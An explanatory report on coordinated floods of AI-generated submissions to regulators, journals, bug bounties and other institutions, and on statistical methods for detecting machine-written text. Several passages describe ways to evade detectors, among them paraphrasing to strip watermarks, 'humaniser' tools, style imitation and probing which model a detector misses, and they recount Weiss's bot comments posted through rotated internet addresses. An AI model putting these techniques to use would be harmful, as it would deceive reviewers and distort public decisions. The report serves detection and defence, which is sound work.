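# Detecting coordinated floods of AI-generated submissions to institutions that accept public input

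## What a flood of submissions is and why it strains an institution

Many institutions base their decisions partly on written material that almost anyone may send them. A regulator that proposes a rule invites public comments and collects them in a docket, the public file of that rulemaking. Journals receive manuscripts, employers receive job applications, and funders receive grant proposals. Software companies and open-source projects run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Each of these items is a submission, and the submissions an institution receives in one call, docket or period make up its pool.

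A flood is a surge in the number or length of submissions that strains the people who must deal with them. Institutions that accept public input handle it in much the same way. Submissions arrive through an open channel, usually a web form or an email address. People read them, often quickly screening out the hopeless ones before reviewing the rest more closely. The institution then decides whether to issue the rule, accept the paper, pay the bounty, invite the candidate or fund the project. The number of submissions can double in a few months, while the number of competent readers grows slowly.

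Advocacy groups have long flooded regulators with thousands of copies of one letter. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such floods easier to produce. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce a text in a minute or two that looks as though somebody worked on it, and to produce a thousand that all differ from one another.

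### Effort as an unplanned filter

The effort of writing used to keep most submission pools manageable, though hardly anyone had planned it that way. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, describe this as a legacy system that relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit volume. In the model of journal publishing in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), an author submits a paper if the expected value of reaching a human reviewer exceeds the cost of producing the paper. The same rule applies to the other institutions.

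Suppose a bug bounty pays $500 for a valid report. If a reporter's time is worth $20 an hour and a plausible report takes two hours to write, each report costs $40, so submitting one makes financial sense only if its chance of winning the reward is above 8%. If a language model cuts the writing to two minutes, the cost drops to about 67 cents and the break-even chance to about one in 750. Everyone whose chance lies between those two figures now has a reason to submit, even if they are honest.

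Individuals rarely weigh costs and benefits this neatly, as Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) acknowledge in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, but they argue that the rule often predicts how a whole population behaves. They cite an older case that did not involve language models, in which reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

The effort of writing was also a crude filter, because it held back both weak submissions and good ones from people who lacked time, money or fluency in the language. Schneier and Sanders note that the wealthy could always hire someone to write for them, and that researchers whose first language is not English often had to. People without these advantages clearly benefit now that writing is easier, so an institution cannot treat every extra submission as an attack.

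### The cost asymmetry

Suppose that a submission takes two minutes to generate and one hour to review. A sender can generate a thousand in about 33 hours, less than a working week. The institution needs 1,000 hours to review them, or 25 forty-hour weeks of one reviewer's time, so each hour of generation creates thirty hours of review. If each submission took eight hours to write, the sender would do eight times as much work as the institution and probably would not send a thousand. A fast screen narrows the gap but does not close it. At five minutes per submission, rejecting all thousand still takes 83 hours, two and a half times what the sender spent.

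Two minutes is a reasonable assumption. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, gathers evidence on fifty kinds of text that now take far less effort to produce. At one Californian cybersecurity firm, drafting a sales email went from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. In *Flooded Zones Part 1* on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal (2026) quotes Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, who needed 54 seconds to have an AI tool write up an experiment that Wimmer had never performed. Both figures are anecdotal and cover only drafting. A sender who checks whether the bug exists or the references are real still spends hours, so the asymmetry is widest for senders who check nothing.

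Computer security engineers have known this problem for decades as the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker swamps a server with requests. Rosenthal writes that such attacks work when the attacker needs less effort to consume the victim's resources than the victim needs to supply them. Rosenthal helped design a protocol that uses "effort balancing", which requires whoever requests a service to have already invested more effort, at every stage, than whoever supplies it. Writing a paper or a grant proposal used to take enough labour to have a similar effect, although nobody designed it to.

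An institution with a fixed number of reviewing hours can respond to more submissions by making people wait longer, reviewing fewer submissions or reviewing each one less carefully. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions make review less accurate, and the lower accuracy encourages still more submissions, presumably because a weak paper has a better chance of being accepted. Faster screening tools don't necessarily solve the problem. *Certification under Cheap Generation* distinguishes flawed papers, which an automated check can catch, from marginal ones, which are technically sound but add little. If easier writing brings in enough marginal papers, delays grow even as the checking improves.

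One journal has recorded something like the pressure these models describe. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, notes that manuscripts with substantial AI-generated text made up most of the increase. The journal rejects most of its low-quality AI-assisted submissions, many at the first editorial screen, but Gartenberg and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, still call the burden on volunteer editors and reviewers substantial.

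### Clarkesworld, 2023

*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, was the first well-known institution to stop taking submissions because of a flood. It accepts stories from anyone at any time and pays 12 cents a word. It normally received about 1,100 submissions a month. Some were always plagiarised, but few enough that the staff could handle them by hand.

Plagiarized submissions to the magazine *Clarkesworld* rose late in 2022, and chatbot-written ones followed. Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, reported that 38% of February's submissions so far had ended in a ban for the sender. Within days the share was higher. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023) relays figures that Clarke gave the *New York Times* of 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones in a few weeks. On 20 February more than fifty submissions came in before noon,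 and Clarke closed the magazine to new stories. The total was barely above a normal month's, but readers had to dig through the generated stories to reach the others. Clarke told Quartz that the flood was interfering with the handling of work the magazine had asked for.

*Clarkesworld* reopened in March 2023. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, excluding generated stories that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than the year before. Stories that Clarke only suspected of AI assistance also rose by about 130 a month, so they accounted for almost all of the growth. Only 179 stories reached the second round of reading, and none of them were suspected of AI assistance.

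The magazine can stay open because it changed the order in which it reads stories. An automated check moves suspicious stories to a separate queue that Clarke alone reads. Clarke bans an author only when certain, returns wrongly diverted stories to the main queue, and has published some of them. Clarke says the system has withstood surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine. It does not save labour, though. Clarke calls the check a "pressure valve" and says it has added substantially to one person's workload. All these counts rest on Clarke's own judgement of which stories a machine wrote, and outsiders cannot check that judgement because Clarke keeps the workings of the check secret to stop spammers from adapting.

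### Four properties that people confuse

Nobody seems to have organised the *Clarkesworld* flood. Clarke traced it to websites and channels that promote writing as easy money and steer people towards well-paying magazines that are always open to submissions. Hundreds of strangers followed the same advice in the same weeks. Calling such a surge an AI attack conflates four properties that a submission can have separately: being machine-written, coordinated, falsely attributed or worthless.

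A submission is machine-written if a language model produced the text. For example, a citizen who lives beside a planned waste plant might tell a chatbot about the lorries that already pass the house, correct the draft and send it to the regulator under their own name. That comment is machine-written but has none of the other properties on the list. Schneier and Sanders regard this use as good for democracy, but object to lobbyists using the same tool to write many letters and pass them off as the views of separate people.

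Submissions are coordinated when one person or group organises them, whether or not the people named on them agreed to take part. For example, a nurses' union may write a letter about staffing rules and ask its members to send it. The letters are coordinated even though the nurses are real and agree with the text, a person wrote it, and the argument may be a good one. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report for a US federal advisory body on administrative procedure, calls this practice a "mass comment campaign", in which an organisation arranges for many identical or nearly identical comments.

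A submission is falsely attributed, whatever its content, if it is signed with the name of an invented person or of a real person who did not consent. For example, an engineer who fears dismissal might use a made-up name to submit an accurate account of a safety failure, and that account may be the most useful submission in the docket.

A submission is worthless if it gives the institution nothing it can use once somebody has checked it. People can send worthless submissions in good faith, as when a beginner spends a weekend studying a program, mistakes its normal behaviour for a security flaw and reports it by hand.

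The properties can also occur together, and without any language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The docket drew more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million were fake and that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had sent millions of them (Arbel, 2021, for the Associated Press). Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, add that a single submitter accounted for more than seven million, and that on nine occasions over 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. They nevertheless concluded that such comments were not a crisis for rulemaking, and knew of no evidence of widespread substantive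 harm. However, their interviews with agency staff date from 2020, when producing a million different letters took much more work.

Each property needs its own kind of evidence. A close reader may find that a comment is worthless, but will not learn whether the person named on it ever saw it. Proving that a machine wrote a thousand applications does not prove that one person sent them.

### What a sender stands to gain

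Which properties turn up together depends a good deal on what the institution has to offer.

| Institution | What arrives | Who reviews it | What a successful sender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Comments on a proposed rule | Agency staff | The appearance of public support |
| Journal | Manuscripts | Editors and referees | Publications, which count towards jobs and promotion |
| Bug bounty programme | Reports of security flaws | Security engineers and software maintainers | Bounty money |
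| Employer | Job applications | Recruiters and managers | Interviews |
| Grant funder | Proposals | Programme staff and expert panels | Funding |

At the regulator, unlike at the other four institutions, someone who wants to make a position look popular benefits from the number of submissions itself, but that number is impressive only if the names differ. This makes false names attractive, along with astroturfing, which is organised advocacy made to look like spontaneous public opinion. At the other four, each submission is a separate chance at a benefit that has to go to a real person, so a sender usually has reason to use their own name and send more.

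Using AI does improve the odds of success, at least for job seekers. Narayanan cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for contract work, in which using AI raised an applicant's callback rate by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. In science, the incentive is "publish or perish", the custom of judging researchers by how much they publish, which Gartenberg and colleagues blame alongside the technology. A thousand applicants or authors who each respond to such incentives on their own can fill a pool of submissions as fully as a coordinated campaign can.

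### How common floods are, and who sends them

Schmitz and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to find out whether floods are happening, though they looked only at government. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They use "agents" loosely, to include ordinary chatbots. In 87% of their cases the model only wrote text, and people handled the rest of the process.

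They distinguish floods of more submissions from floods of longer or more complex ones. Of their 84 cases, 50 (60%) involved more submissions, 76 (90%) involved longer or more complex ones, and 42 (50%) involved both. Only eight cases involved a rise in number alone, while 34 involved a rise in length or complexity alone, so an office that only counted submissions would have missed two cases in five. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and a few of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Limiting each person to one submission would not prevent letters of that length.

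The team searched the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries, from benefits and tax to courts and public consultations. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further model calls researched each candidate and then reviewed it sceptically, and a human checked every recommendation to keep or drop one. A case qualified only if there was a specific, plausible way in which AI made submitting easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Rising volume alone did not count as evidence. Fewer than one candidate in twenty qualified, leaving 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions. Officials pointed to AI in 58 of them.

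Schmitz and colleagues do not claim from this that AI caused the surges, or estimate how common floods are. They searched for positive cases, so their results cannot show what share of all services has been flooded. Only 25 cases have volume figures over time, and in some of those, submissions began rising before ChatGPT existed. Demand for public services also changes with policy and the economy. The third test biases the sample as well. Officials can recognise chatbot prose in a long letter but not in a form with ten short boxes, which may partly explain why longer submissions dominate.

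They argue in support of the data that any rival explanation would require officials and reporters in many places to have independently made the same mistake. This argument has some weight, but less than it appears to, because officials in 11 jurisdictions have read much the same news about chatbots, and an office with a backlog has a reason to prefer an outside cause. The dataset makes it likely that AI-assisted floods are widespread, but it doesn't show how large a part AI played in any one of them. The strain so far has been moderate, and governments have explicitly responded in a little over half of the cases.

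Most of the cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, such as claimants who contest a benefit decision because contesting it has become easy. Some involve individual cheating, like the AI-generated medical certificates submitted with disability benefit claims in Brazil. Only a few are organised campaigns, notably mass filings of freedom-of-information requests and challenges to voters' registrations. Schmitz and colleagues give no counts for these groups, and their sample leaves out journals, employers and bug bounties. The dataset is also built on what officials noticed, so it would probably miss a well-hidden campaign. Still, this evidence suggests that when an institution's submissions double, the cause is more likely to be many separate people using chatbots than a single organiser. The institution needs evidence beyond the size of the flood to show that it is coordinated.

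## Why judging one text at a time is not enough

Several companies sell individual-text detectors, programs that estimate from one text alone whether a machine wrote it, and some institutions already act on the results. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened the submissions to one of its tracks with Pangram, a commercial detector, and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*). The best detectors are now accurate on many kinds of text, but they are a poor tool for finding an organised flood because machine authorship is only one of the four properties that a submission can have.

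### How detectors work

Trained classifiers are one of three families of detectors. Their developers collect human texts, have language models write counterparts on the same subjects, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. Emi and Spero (2024) built Pangram this way. They ran early versions on large numbers of human texts, generated machine-written counterparts of the ones it wrongly flagged, and trained it again. But a classifier is reliable only on the kinds of writing in its training data. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that machine text clusters tightly because it comes from a few models, while human writing varies too much for any sample to cover. A classifier can therefore do well in testing and still misjudge people who write in an unfamiliar way.

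Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking a likely one. After "Thank you for the opportunity to", for example, it gives "comment" a high probability and "melt" almost none. A detector can calculate the same probabilities for a finished text, and if the words are likely throughout, a model probably wrote it. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one popular test, Fast-DetectGPT, calculates a score. The test adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actual words, subtracts the total expected if a model had chosen the word at each point, and divides by the standard deviation. Machine text tends to score higher than human text. These tests need no training, but they work best with access to the model that wrote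 the text, and institutions seldom know which model that was. Nakajima and Mizuno tried four free detectors, two of them of this type, on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. All four missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model.

The third approach is a watermark, which the company running the model adds as the text is generated. In the best-known scheme, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, and the model favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word comment, give or take seven, so a comment with 140 is almost certainly watermarked. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeated paraphrasing by a second model cut the detection of watermarked passages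 from 99.3% to 9.7%. It also reports that an attacker who queried the watermarked model often enough could learn the lists and write text that the checker wrongly attributed to that model. More simply, anyone sending comments to an institution open to everyone can choose a model without a watermark.

### Detection rates and base rates

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that do. Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that a lower threshold catches more machine-written texts but also wrongly flags more human-written ones, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse.

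Staff can't work out from these two rates alone how likely a particular flag is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the pool that machines wrote. Suppose a docket has 10,000 comments, 5% of them machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those. It correctly flags 450 of the 500. People wrote the other 9,500 comments, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 95 of them too. So 95 of its 545 flags are wrong, about one in six. At a false positive rate of 5%, 475 of 925 flags are wrong, more than half.

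| False positive rate | Wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 925 | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 545 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 460 | 2% |
| 0.02% | about 2 | about 452 | 0.4% |

If *b* is the share of submissions that are machine-written, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]. This share rises as machine text becomes rarer. If only 1% of a docket of 10,000 submissions were machine-written, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would produce 99 wrong flags and 90 right ones.

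Even a tiny false positive rate matters when a detector checks many texts, at least where a flag amounts to an accusation. NeurIPS received over 75,000 peer reviews in 2025, and Saha, Juneja and colleagues calculate in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) that a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 reviewers wrongly accused of misconduct.

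### A theoretical ceiling

Sadasivan and colleagues expressed the limit on how good a detector can be in terms of total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For any set of texts, there is some chance that a person's text falls in it and some chance that a model's text does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the model writes exactly what people write, with the same frequencies, and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

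A detector's detection rate is the probability that it flags a machine text, and its false positive rate is the probability that it flags a human text. The gap between the two rates can never exceed the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. Catching 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

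Averaging this ceiling over every possible false positive rate gives the theorem that Sadasivan and colleagues state. It concerns the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector cannot do better than 0.68.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the conclusion that detection must get harder over time also assumes that better models write more like people and so shrink the distance between the two. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but admit that it is very hard to check, since nobody can measure the true distance from a finite sample of texts. They offered two pieces of evidence, which are weak support for a claim about modern models. Larger neural networks more closely matched an artificial "language"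 of three-token sequences, and larger versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, more closely matched web text after the researchers had collapsed the whole vocabulary into five groups.

Later results count against the assumption, at least for models writing in their ordinary style. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each of 23 models released between June 2023 and August 2026. At a false positive rate of 1%, the median detector caught 99.9% of its own model's rewritten abstracts. By the inequality above, the distance between human and machine text in that setting must be about 0.99. The theorem matters more when a sender tries to reduce that distance, for instance by training a model to imitate a particular group of people. It also applies to one text at a time, and Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*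 that the limit on detection accuracy rises towards certainty as a detector sees more texts from the same source.

### Weiss's experiment, 2019

Three years before ChatGPT, Weiss showed in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that a language model could dominate the comments on a federal proposal. Idaho had asked for permission to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal agency in charge was collecting comments online. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations about similar proposals in 17 states, after replacing the other states' place names with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments, of which Weiss read 2,082 and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

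A short program then pasted these into the web form over four days, with random pauses in between. The site accepted 897 from a single university internet address before it stopped responding to that address, and Weiss sent the rest through 20 others in Seattle and Frankfurt. The program supplied 55.3% of the docket's 1,810 comments. Weiss had put an identifying tag on each of the program's comments, and withdrew them all on the first business day after the comment period closed. The operation would have cost less than $100.

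Weiss also tested whether people could tell the program's comments from those of other submitters. Of 198 online workers surveyed, 108 passed a preliminary test with obvious examples. Each of the 108 then judged 20 comments drawn from a bank of 50 by the program and 50 by other submitters, with a bonus for high scores. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They recognised only 31% of the program's comments, and took a third of the other submitters' comments for a bot's, apparently because of typing errors, capital letters and stray brackets.

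The result was a fair warning at the time, but it does not describe the present. The judges spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and every comment was under 500 characters. The study did not test agency staff or detection software. Few people had read much machine-written text in 2019. Many have now, and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that frequent users are good at recognising it. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can do this, but point out that they cannot keep up with a flood of submissions, which is why institutions turn to software.

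### How accurate the software is now

Jabarian and Imas audited four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and on counterparts written by four AI models. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged none of the novels or résumés and at most 0.75% of the passages in any other genre. It missed at most 2% of the machine text from any model in any genre. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of short reviews. An older open-source classifier wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the test texts, which makes all four look more accurate than they would with thresholds chosen in advance.

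Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products at their default settings. On 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught at least 99% of the pieces that leading models wrote from a simple request. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check on 200 human texts and a set of texts by recent models, in which Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes.

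The strongest figure comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed and found that it wrongly flagged one, a rate of 0.02%. At that rate, about two of the 452 flags in the docket of 10,000 comments would be wrong. At the top of their confidence interval, 0.11%, about ten would be. Base rates alone are therefore a reason to reject older detectors, but not the current generation.

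Most of these tests use published writing, and Saha and colleagues warn that the companies may have trained their detectors on those same texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives more reassuring evidence, because college applicants' essays are less likely to have been in anyone's training data. On essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false positive rates for the verdict "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts, so an institution that treats every hint of AI as a flag will have more false positives than the headline rates suggest.

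### Short, edited and unfamiliar texts

Many public comments are short. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of federal dockets on AI, set aside about 2,000 form comments of under two pages, and half of those had 113 words or fewer. Short texts give detectors less evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that the scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter, so more of them cross a fixed threshold by chance. It proposes a detector that can answer "not enough text". *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays of about 300 words in steps to 50, and every detector it tested performed worse.

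In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a classifier for Kazakh flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts as machine-written at its default threshold. Training it on short texts halved that rate. Setting a separate threshold for that length lowered the rate to 1.3%, but the classifier then caught only 67.3% of the machine-written excerpts. Commercial detectors for English do better. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram largely held up below 50 words, but they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable at that length. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) excluded texts under 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, because of Pangram's requirements.

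Edited text is harder to judge because the correct label is unclear. Saha and colleagues had models polish the grammar and flow of peer reviews from 2017 or earlier while keeping the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as fully AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Pangram had flagged none of the originals.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures. After a model had reworked human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The two studies measured different things. Karr and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the abstracts to improve the prose, not just to correct them, and counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only the verdict "AI". The chance that an honest writer who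 uses a chatbot gets flagged therefore depends heavily on how the request is worded and how the institution interprets the score.

Karr and colleagues also ran the machine-edited and machine-written abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. The two detectors then flagged about 4% of them or fewer, so someone who honestly used AI only for editing was more likely to be flagged than someone who used a humaniser to cheat. Paraphrasing worked less well for Saha and colleagues, who tried it on fully machine-written reviews. Pangram still marked 92.8% of them as AI or mixed. Imitating an author's style can also evade detection. Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter for scientific writing.

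New models also make detection harder. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the share of AI-rewritten abstracts Pangram passed as fully human ranged from 6.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. If Muse-Glimmer had written the 500 machine-written comments in the example, and Pangram did as badly on comments, it would catch about 100 of them instead of 450. Nakajima and Mizuno also ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model. Together these caught nearly all the rewritten abstracts, but they also flagged 11.9% of the human ones. An organiser who can buy access to the same detector can test which model's text it misses.

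Good detectors also disagree with each other. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, of which Pangram labelled 108 as AI-written and GPTZero labelled the same 108 as human-written. There was no independent record of who had written the articles.

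### Pangram on 144 FCC comments

*AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, from the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reports the results of running Pangram on every comment in two FCC proceedings, one on moving telephone networks to internet technology (61 comments) and one on satellite licensing (83). Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments (91%) as fully human-written. It found some sign of AI in the other 13 and labelled only two of them as fully AI-generated.

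A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 1.4 flags among 144 human comments, so both flags could be mistakes. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured on abstracts, the expected number is 0.03, and both flags are probably right. Nobody has published a false positive rate for regulatory filings, so choosing between these readings is a guess. Either way, there was no flood. Someone who wanted to fake popular support would pick a more famous docket than these two, which drew mostly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. The result is therefore weak evidence about floods in general, as the institute acknowledges.

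Filings that scored as partly AI-written are more informative than the totals. Pangram scores a long document in overlapping windows, and a filing by the satellite company Embratel had 17. The opening sections, on the company's background and on foreign ownership, scored 4% or less, while later sections on spacing rules and data reporting mostly scored above 50%. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI for the routine ones. That is plausible, though the scores alone cannot confirm it. A regulator has no reason to discount such a filing. Anthropic's Claude wrote the post reporting these results, from prompts by the institute's president.

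### What a perfect detector would miss

Even a detector that made none of these errors would have found almost nothing in the 2017 net neutrality docket, because the fake comments there did not come from language models. It would also give the same result for a chatbot-written comment whether the person named on it had sent it or a stranger had used that person's name without permission, because the text is the same in both cases.

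Judging one text at a time also cannot reveal coordination. A perfect detector would have flagged all 1,001 of Weiss's comments in the Idaho docket, but it would also have flagged 1,001 comments from Idahoans who had each asked a chatbot for help. The website's connection records, not the text of any comment, showed that 897 comments came from one university address, which pointed to a single sender.

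## Estimating how much of a pool is machine-written

An institution that cannot tell what wrote each submission can still estimate what share of its pool came from a language model. In the example docket of 10,000 comments, a detector with a detection rate *d* of 90% and a false positive rate *f* of 1% raised 545 flags. Staff could not know which 95 of them were wrong, but the total is useful anyway. If *a* is the machine-written share of the pool, the detector flags *ad* + (1 − *a*)*f* of it, and rearranging gives

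*a* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

With 5.45% flagged, *a* comes to 4.45/89, or 5%, which is the true share. The formula subtracts the false flags expected from such a detector, so they don't distort the estimate. This is a population-level method, meaning that it tests the pool as a whole and doesn't need to determine who or what wrote any one submission. It works only if both error rates hold for the pool. If the senders had used a model whose text the detector catches only a fifth of the time, the detector would raise about 195 flags, and the same formula would give about 1%.

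### The mixture method

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used word frequencies to estimate the share of machine-written text in peer reviews, without classifying any text. Peer reviews are the reports that referees write on papers submitted to a conference. Some AI conferences publish them in bulk, and the older reviews predate ChatGPT.

They first built two sets of reference texts. The human set was 40,132 reviews written for the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. For the machine set, they gave GPT-4 papers and reviewing instructions and had it write the reviews.

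They then split both sets into sentences and counted, for every adjective, the share of human sentences and the share of machine sentences that contained it. Adjectives gave steadier results than nouns, verbs or adverbs. They left out technical terms, which depend on a paper's subject. These frequencies give two probabilities for any sentence *x*. P(*x*) is the probability that a human reviewer's sentence contains exactly the adjectives in *x*. To calculate it, they multiplied together the human frequency of each listed adjective that appears in *x* and one minus the human frequency of each one that doesn't. Q(*x*) is the same calculation with the machine frequencies. The multiplication treats adjectives as if they occurred independently, which is false but makes the calculation manageable.

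Next they modelled the pool as a mixture, (1 − *a*)P + *a*Q, in which each sentence has a probability *a* of coming from the machine distribution. For any candidate value of *a*, the log-likelihood measures how well that mixture explains the sentences actually in the pool:

log L(*a*) = Σ log[(1 − *a*)P(*x*) + *a*Q(*x*)], added up over every sentence *x*

The estimate is the value of *a* that makes this sum largest. A sentence with no telling adjectives is almost equally probable under P and Q, so it barely affects the estimate, while a sentence containing "meticulous" raises it. In the 2024 ICLR reviews, "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, and "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely.

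### A worked example with one word

Suppose that a word occurs in 0.1% of the sentences people write and in 2% of the sentences a model writes, a gap of 1.9 points. If the word occurs in 0.29% of a pool's sentences, it is 0.19 points above the human rate, so the machine-written share *a* is 0.19/1.9, or 10%. With only one word, this is also the value that maximises the likelihood. With hundreds of words, each would give a slightly different estimate, and maximising the likelihood combines them into one.

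The estimate's precision depends on the number of sentences. In 100,000 sentences the word should appear about 290 times, give or take 17, and an error of 17 shifts *a* by about 0.9 points.

| Sentences | Expected sentences with the word | Typical error in *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one document) | 0.06 | 63 points |
| 10,000 | 29 | 2.8 points |
| 100,000 | 290 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 0.3 points |

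A single document of 20 sentences provides almost no useful evidence. It usually won't contain the word, but neither would two-thirds of machine-written documents of that length, so the word's absence lowers the probability that a machine wrote the document only from 10% to 7%. Using hundreds of words instead of one narrows the range in every row of the table, but a single document still provides less evidence than a large pool.

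### Testing the method on known mixtures

Liang and colleagues first tested the method on pools whose composition they knew. They mixed pre-ChatGPT reviews with generated ones in eleven proportions from 0% to 25% and compared the estimate with the true share. The estimate was off by less than 1.8 percentage points for ICLR reviews and less than 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference whose reviews were not used to build the reference texts.

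The same test also covered detectors that classify each sentence, with the share of flagged sentences as the estimate. One detector flagged about 99% of the sentences and another about 0.2%, whatever the true share was. A classifier trained on the same reference texts did better but was off by up to 11.2 points. These detectors dated from 2023 and worked on single sentences, so the comparison makes the mixture method look better than it would against today's detectors. But the mixture method only counts words and needed less than a ten-millionth of the detectors' computation, so an agency could run it on a docket of millions of comments with an ordinary computer.

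Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, extended the method to consumer complaints, job postings and press releases, and tested it on samples of each with a known share of machine-written text. Of these, consumer complaints are the closest to what a regulator receives from the public. The error for corporate press releases stayed below 3.3 percentage points.

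### Why more samples help

The ceiling that Sadasivan and colleagues put on detection applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues worked out how quickly it rises with more texts. Each text from the same source tilts the evidence slightly in the same direction. Over *n* texts the tilt grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so the tilt eventually stands out. If δ is the total variation distance between human and machine writing, the number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC ε grows as

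(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the distance quadruples the number of samples needed. In one experiment, a classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 73% on single texts and 97% on pairs of texts from the same source.

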